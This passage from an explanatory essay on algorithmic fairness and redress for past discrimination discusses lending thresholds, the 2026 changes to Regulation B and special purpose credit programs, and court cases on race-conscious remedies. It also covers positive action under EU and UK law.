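Adjusting the prediction and lowering the threshold have the same effect on an applicant who gets a loan either way, because neither makes her more likely to repay. They differ in who else gets a loan, since only adjusting the prediction can, in principle, direct loans to the families that lost most from past discrimination.

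The two methods also differ in what the lender knows afterwards. If the lender replaces the 50 in its files with an 80, it will set aside too little money for defaults, and the applicant may believe the figure and borrow more than she can repay. A lender that lowers the threshold keeps the true estimate and can see what the policy costs. A lender could get the benefits of both methods by keeping the two predictions separate, as in Silva's proposal, and using the prediction for the actual world to check whether a loan alone would help the applicant.

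If a loan alone would not help the applicant, the remaining option is to change her circumstances, for example by helping with a down payment. This is the only response in the table that leaves her better off on average without leaving the lender worse off. But someone has to pay for the help, and it has to be effective. Money can replace lost savings fairly quickly, but a year of tuition can't make up for twelve years at a bad school.

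Lowering an admissions threshold can also change people's circumstances, though more slowly. In Heidari and Kleinberg's model, if a college admits a disadvantaged student and she succeeds, her children have better chances too. If she fails, her children start where she did, so a college that lowers its threshold for her also has good reason to pay for tutoring.

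## Whether the law allows it

A lender that wants to lower its threshold or pay part of a deposit for families harmed by a racist policy will often identify them by race, which American law generally forbids lenders to consider. Since 1976 the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) has made an exception for special purpose credit programs, which offer loans to a group that has trouble getting credit. In 2026 the federal government barred commercial lenders from using race or sex to choose that group. States and cities must also satisfy the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, which sometimes lets them use race to remedy discrimination they took part in.

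### How lending by race became legal

Congress passed ECOA in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and added race, religion, national origin and age two years later. The 1976 law also stated that a lender does not discriminate when it refuses a special purpose credit program's loans to people outside the chosen group. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the legislators who settled the final text wanted commercial lenders to have this exception only where the public record clearly showed that people would otherwise be denied credit.

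Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, required a commercial lender to write a plan naming the group its lending programme would serve. The group had to be one whose members would probably be refused a loan or offered worse terms under the lender's usual standards. The lender could then require every participant to share a characteristic such as race.

This test concerns present difficulty in getting credit, whatever the cause. In the earlier example, the lender refused 70 of the 100 applicants in group B. It could have designed a program for any of them without knowing that a past policy accounted for only 15 of the refusals.

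Lenders were still unsure whether the Fair Housing Act, which also covers mortgages and has no matching exception, allowed such programs. Agencies tried to reassure them with three sets of guidance. In December 2020 the CFPB explained what a written plan had to contain. A year later HUD, the federal housing department, concluded that programs complying with ECOA were acceptable under the Fair Housing Act. In February 2022 eight agencies encouraged lenders to consider such programs, according to regreport.info's *Agencies make clear special purpose credit programs available to underserved communities* (2022).

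Some banks chose borrowers by neighbourhood rather than by race. In August 2022 Bank of America began offering mortgages with no down payment in selected Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods of five cities. Eligibility depended on income and the home's location. Between 2022 and 2024, programs connected with the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac saved about 57,000 borrowers of all races $82 million, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (2026), which campaigns for such programs. That is about $1,400 each, far less than the down-payment help that Black applicants who were refused loans would need, by So and colleagues' estimate.

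### The reversal of 2025 and 2026

The federal government withdrew its support in less than a year. HUD withdrew its guidance in September 2025, according to *Interagency Rescission of the Interagency Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs* (2026). In November the CFPB proposed a new version of Regulation B, which drew about 64,500 comments. The bureau published the final rule, unchanged from the proposal, on 22 April 2026, and the rule took effect on 21 July.

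Commercial lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who can join a program. They may still use some other protected characteristics, such as age, but only with evidence that each participant would be denied credit because of that characteristic without the program. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that these conditions make the programs almost impossible to run. A bank that collected such evidence about its own lending would be documenting discrimination that ECOA already forbids. The new conditions do not apply to non-profit programs or to those that a law authorises.

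The CFPB withdrew its 2020 opinion on 17 June 2026. On 25 August the FDIC, NCUA, OCC, CFPB, HUD, DOJ and FHFA jointly withdrew the 2022 statement, and the eighth signatory, the Federal Reserve, withdrew it separately, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The seven agencies wrote that federal law does not authorise general "equity" programmes "absent specific cases of unlawful discrimination". ICBA, a trade association for small banks, had opposed the change to eligibility, arguing that a ban on using race or sex would make the programmes less effective at extending credit to underserved areas (*Agencies rescind SPCP statement*, 2026).

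### Disparate impact

The new rule also removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under this test, a lender could break the law through disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral policy disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender meant no harm. The lender could defend the policy by showing that it met a legitimate business need that no less harmful policy could reasonably meet equally well.

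The wealth cut-off that approves 60 people in group A and 30 in group B would invite a disparate impact claim. Suppose the lender could predict repayment just as well by adding records of rent payments, and would then approve 60 and 38. The effects test would favour this second rule, whether redlining or something else had caused the gap. It would not require the 45 approvals in group B that redress calls for if the last seven meant more defaults. Disparate impact law can therefore undo part of the effect of a past policy without anyone measuring that effect, but only as far as the lender's business needs allow.

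According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) does not mention the effects of a lender's conduct, and earlier regulators had relied on congressional reports instead. The National Consumer Law Center answers that ECOA's phrase "on the basis of" also appears in the employment law under which the Supreme Court first accepted disparate impact in 1971, and that courts and regulators had read ECOA as covering disparate impact for fifty years.

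Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under some state laws and under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 allows them. HUD has proposed repealing its own disparate-impact regulation, but the Court's ruling would stand. For car loans and credit cards, borrowers would have to rely on state law or persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA.

The official commentary on the new rule also treats a neutral fact as discriminatory if a lender uses it as a stand-in for race with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people. A bank seeking to redress past discrimination might therefore break the rule if it gave extra weight to an applicant's address in order to raise approvals of Black applicants, even if it never recorded anyone's race.

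Two lawsuits challenge the changes. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026, but did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considered the case. The last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), which expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the CFPB may well win on disparate impact. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). It challenges the limits on special purpose credit programs, the removal of disparate impact and the narrowing of the ban on discouraging people from applying for loans.

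### Most fairness methods as affirmative action

Lending regulations can change with each administration, whereas courts set the constitutional limits on government. *Affirmative Algorithms* argues that courts would probably treat most methods for making algorithms fair as affirmative action, because the methods use race to change a score or cut-off.

In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan admissions system that scored applicants out of 150 and gave 20 points to those from underrepresented minorities. The counterfactually fair rule for the invented law school has the same form, since it subtracts four marks from every white applicant's predicted grade. Warping, which matches ranks between groups, conflicts with a 1991 ban on adjusting employment test results by race.

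Ho and Xiang consider three ways around the problem and find all of them risky. A developer could argue that race is only one of many inputs, but Michigan also considered grades, essays and much else. Using race to train a model and ignoring it afterwards looks more neutral, but can make the model worse. In their example, minority students take fewer optional computer science courses because they feel unwelcome. The number of courses predicts job performance for other applicants but hardly does for these students, so a hiring model that can't distinguish the groups rejects capable minority applicants. A developer could also use stand-ins for race, but a court may treat them as race if it thinks race was the motive for using them.

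### Corrections sized to an institution's own discrimination

They find a better model in cases about government contracts. In *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989), the Supreme Court rejected a rule that reserved 30 per cent of the value of city construction contracts for minority-owned firms, because the city had too little evidence of discrimination. But the Court accepted that a city could act if it had a "strong basis in evidence" that a remedy was needed. This could include evidence that the city had been a "passive participant" in discrimination by private firms.

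Governments have since commissioned studies that compare the share of qualified firms owned by minorities with the share of contracts those firms receive. Some studies also use statistics to rule out other explanations for the gap. A government with enough evidence may set numerical goals or let a minority-owned firm win a contract with a slightly higher bid. Ho and Xiang base their test on these cases. It would let an institution's algorithm take race into account explicitly, but only to correct for harm the institution itself did.

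Suppose the lender in the earlier example is a city agency that carried out the past policy alongside private banks. Economists attribute nine of the 15 lost approvals to the agency and six to the banks.

| What the agency corrects for | Extra approvals in B |
|---|---|
| The whole gap between the groups | 30 |
| The whole effect of the past policy | 15 |
| The agency's own part in the policy | 9 |

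This approach would support nine extra approvals. It might support all 15 if the agency had also funded the banks while they discriminated, but it would not support 30. Ho and Xiang imagine a finding that Michigan's preferences for the children of former students had put minority applicants at an average disadvantage of 20 points. The university could then have defended the 20 points it gave minority applicants as equal to that disadvantage.

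The same reasoning can also justify a smaller correction. A court in Wisconsin allowed a risk tool to use separate scales for men and women because women reoffend less often. If courts had previously been more lenient towards women, some of the difference in reoffending rates would reflect that leniency, and the separate scales would preserve it.

*Affirmative Algorithms* concedes that under this approach an institution with no past wrongs cannot act, even if tests show that its new algorithm will be biased. An institution may use evidence of wrongs from any number of years ago, as long as they are still linked to the present, but that link can end. In 2007 the Supreme Court refused to let past segregation justify a Kentucky school district's use of race, because the district had already been released from a court order to desegregate.

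### Washington State's homebuyer loans

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ended the use of race in admissions to promote diversity. Ho and Xiang had already judged the diversity argument a poor fit for algorithms. The Court still allowed governments to use race to remedy "specific, identified instances of past discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute". This exception supports Ho and Xiang's preference for the contracting cases, but it does not cover policies that were unjust yet broke no law.

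In February 2026, a federal judge in the Western District of Washington applied that standard to housing in *Foundation Against Intolerance and Racism v. Walker*. Washington State gives some first-time buyers interest-free loans for down payments and closing costs. Buyers must have a household income of no more than 120 per cent of the local median. They or a parent, grandparent or great-grandparent must also have lived in the state before April 1968 and belong to one of several racial or ethnic groups. They do not have to show that anyone discriminated against their family. The challengers included a woman with an income of $71,300 who met every requirement except the one on race.

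The state had commissioned the National Fair Housing Alliance to study the state's own history. The study found that county officials kept recording deeds that banned non-white owners after 1948, when courts could no longer enforce such bans. The state also licensed estate agents whose association encouraged the bans, and let cities use zoning to keep neighbourhoods segregated. The judge found this evidence specific enough to justify a remedy and refused to suspend the programme.

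The remedy also had to be "narrowly tailored", or no broader than necessary. The judge noted that the state had tried programmes open to every race and must review this one at least every five years. The programme also limits its loans to groups with below-average homeownership. The state average is 64 per cent, compared with 68.5 per cent for white residents and 37.4 per cent for Black residents. Japanese Americans can't take part because 74 per cent of them own homes, although the study describes discrimination against them too.

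That exclusion combines the two targets, because the state owes a remedy for past discrimination but only groups with a present gap receive it. Under a redress target, Japanese American families would qualify if even more of them would have owned homes without the discrimination. The judge also did not require an estimate of how much of each gap the state had caused, so the evidence he accepted falls well short of the calculation Ho and Xiang propose.

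The ruling is preliminary. The court decided only that the challengers had not shown they were likely to win, and the state could still lose at trial or on appeal.

### The case against Evanston

Evanston's housing grants face a similar challenge. Six people who are not Black, but whose parents or other ancestors lived in the city between 1919 and 1969, sued in 2024 because they could not qualify as descendants. In March 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case but did not decide whether the programme was constitutional, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Flinn v. City of Evanston*. The city argues that the plaintiffs sued too late and had not applied for the grants. *Feds OK to join discrimination lawsuit vs Evanston racial reparations program* (Bilyk, 2026) reports that the judge allowed the federal government to join the plaintiffs in October.

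The Justice Department's *United States' Motion to Intervene* (2026) argues that Evanston gives grants to Black residents and their descendants without asking where in the city the family lived, how long it lived there, or whether the city discriminated against it. The motion adds that people of other races who suffered discrimination by Evanston in the same years get nothing. The government therefore argues that the grants are not tailored to specific past wrongs, and that they also violate the Fair Housing Act.

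The Washington judge rejected a similar demand for proof from each family, but he relied on decisions of a regional appeals court that do not bind a judge in Illinois. Washington's programme also has an income limit and regular reviews of whether it is still needed. Evanston's advantage is a closer link between the wrong and the payer, since it bases its case on the city's own zoning. If the judge in Illinois requires proof of individual harm, a redress programme would need records like the kidney patients' laboratory reports, and few families have such records for housing.

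### Where redress has an advantage in court

A parity target is hard to defend under these cases because its size depends on the gap between groups rather than on a past wrong. In 2005 a federal appeals court rejected Washington's use of race in awarding road contracts. The state had relied on a disparity of about two percentage points without considering whether minority-owned firms could have done more work. A redress target is based on an identified wrong and an estimate of its effect, so the programme can end once that effect has been corrected, whereas a lender that tries to keep approval rates equal may have to use race indefinitely.

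These advantages matter less for counterfactual fairness and warping, which remove every effect of race and so could correct for more than a city is responsible for.

Good evidence about which individuals were harmed can also weaken the case for using race, because a government must first seriously consider race-neutral alternatives. If a city can find the families whom its officials refused to insure, it can help them directly and has little reason to ask their race. If it can't find them, race is a rough substitute that includes some families the policy did not affect. Selecting people by documented harm is probably the safest form of redress in court, but it leaves out families whose records have disappeared and includes white families whom the same policy harmed.

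The revised Regulation B bars commercial lenders from limiting a special purpose credit program by race, even if they could estimate past harm perfectly. A bank could still help with down payments on the basis of wealth or income, or fund a non-profit lender that runs its own program. Programs based on need would reach many families harmed by redlining, but they would also reach others, and the help would not be meant to repay any particular family's loss.

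### Positive action in Europe and Britain

European law places less weight on who caused a disadvantage, which fits Wachter and colleagues' view that it pursues substantive equality. The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 lets member states adopt measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to racial or ethnic origin. It does not require the institution taking such measures to have discriminated in the past.

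EU law limits how automatic a preference can be. In 1995 the European Court of Justice rejected a rule in the German city of Bremen that always preferred a woman over an equally qualified man in jobs where women were underrepresented. Two years later it accepted a similar rule because the employer could still choose the man for reasons specific to him. A model that adds a fixed amount to every woman's score looks more like the first rule than the second.

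In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 calls such measures positive action. An organisation may take proportionate steps to help people overcome a disadvantage if it reasonably thinks the disadvantage is connected to a characteristic such as race. But in hiring and promotion, an employer may prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged group only if that candidate is as qualified as the alternative, and may not make a policy of favouring the group.

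Zilka and colleagues' framework, which flags candidates for positive action, suits this rule better than a model that changes the ranking by itself, because a person can still compare the candidates before deciding. But redress remains difficult under the Act. In the law school example, an applicant who scored 65 would have scored 71 if her school had not been underfunded. If an employer used the same test, she would be as qualified as a rival who scored 71 only if the employer could count the score she would have got.
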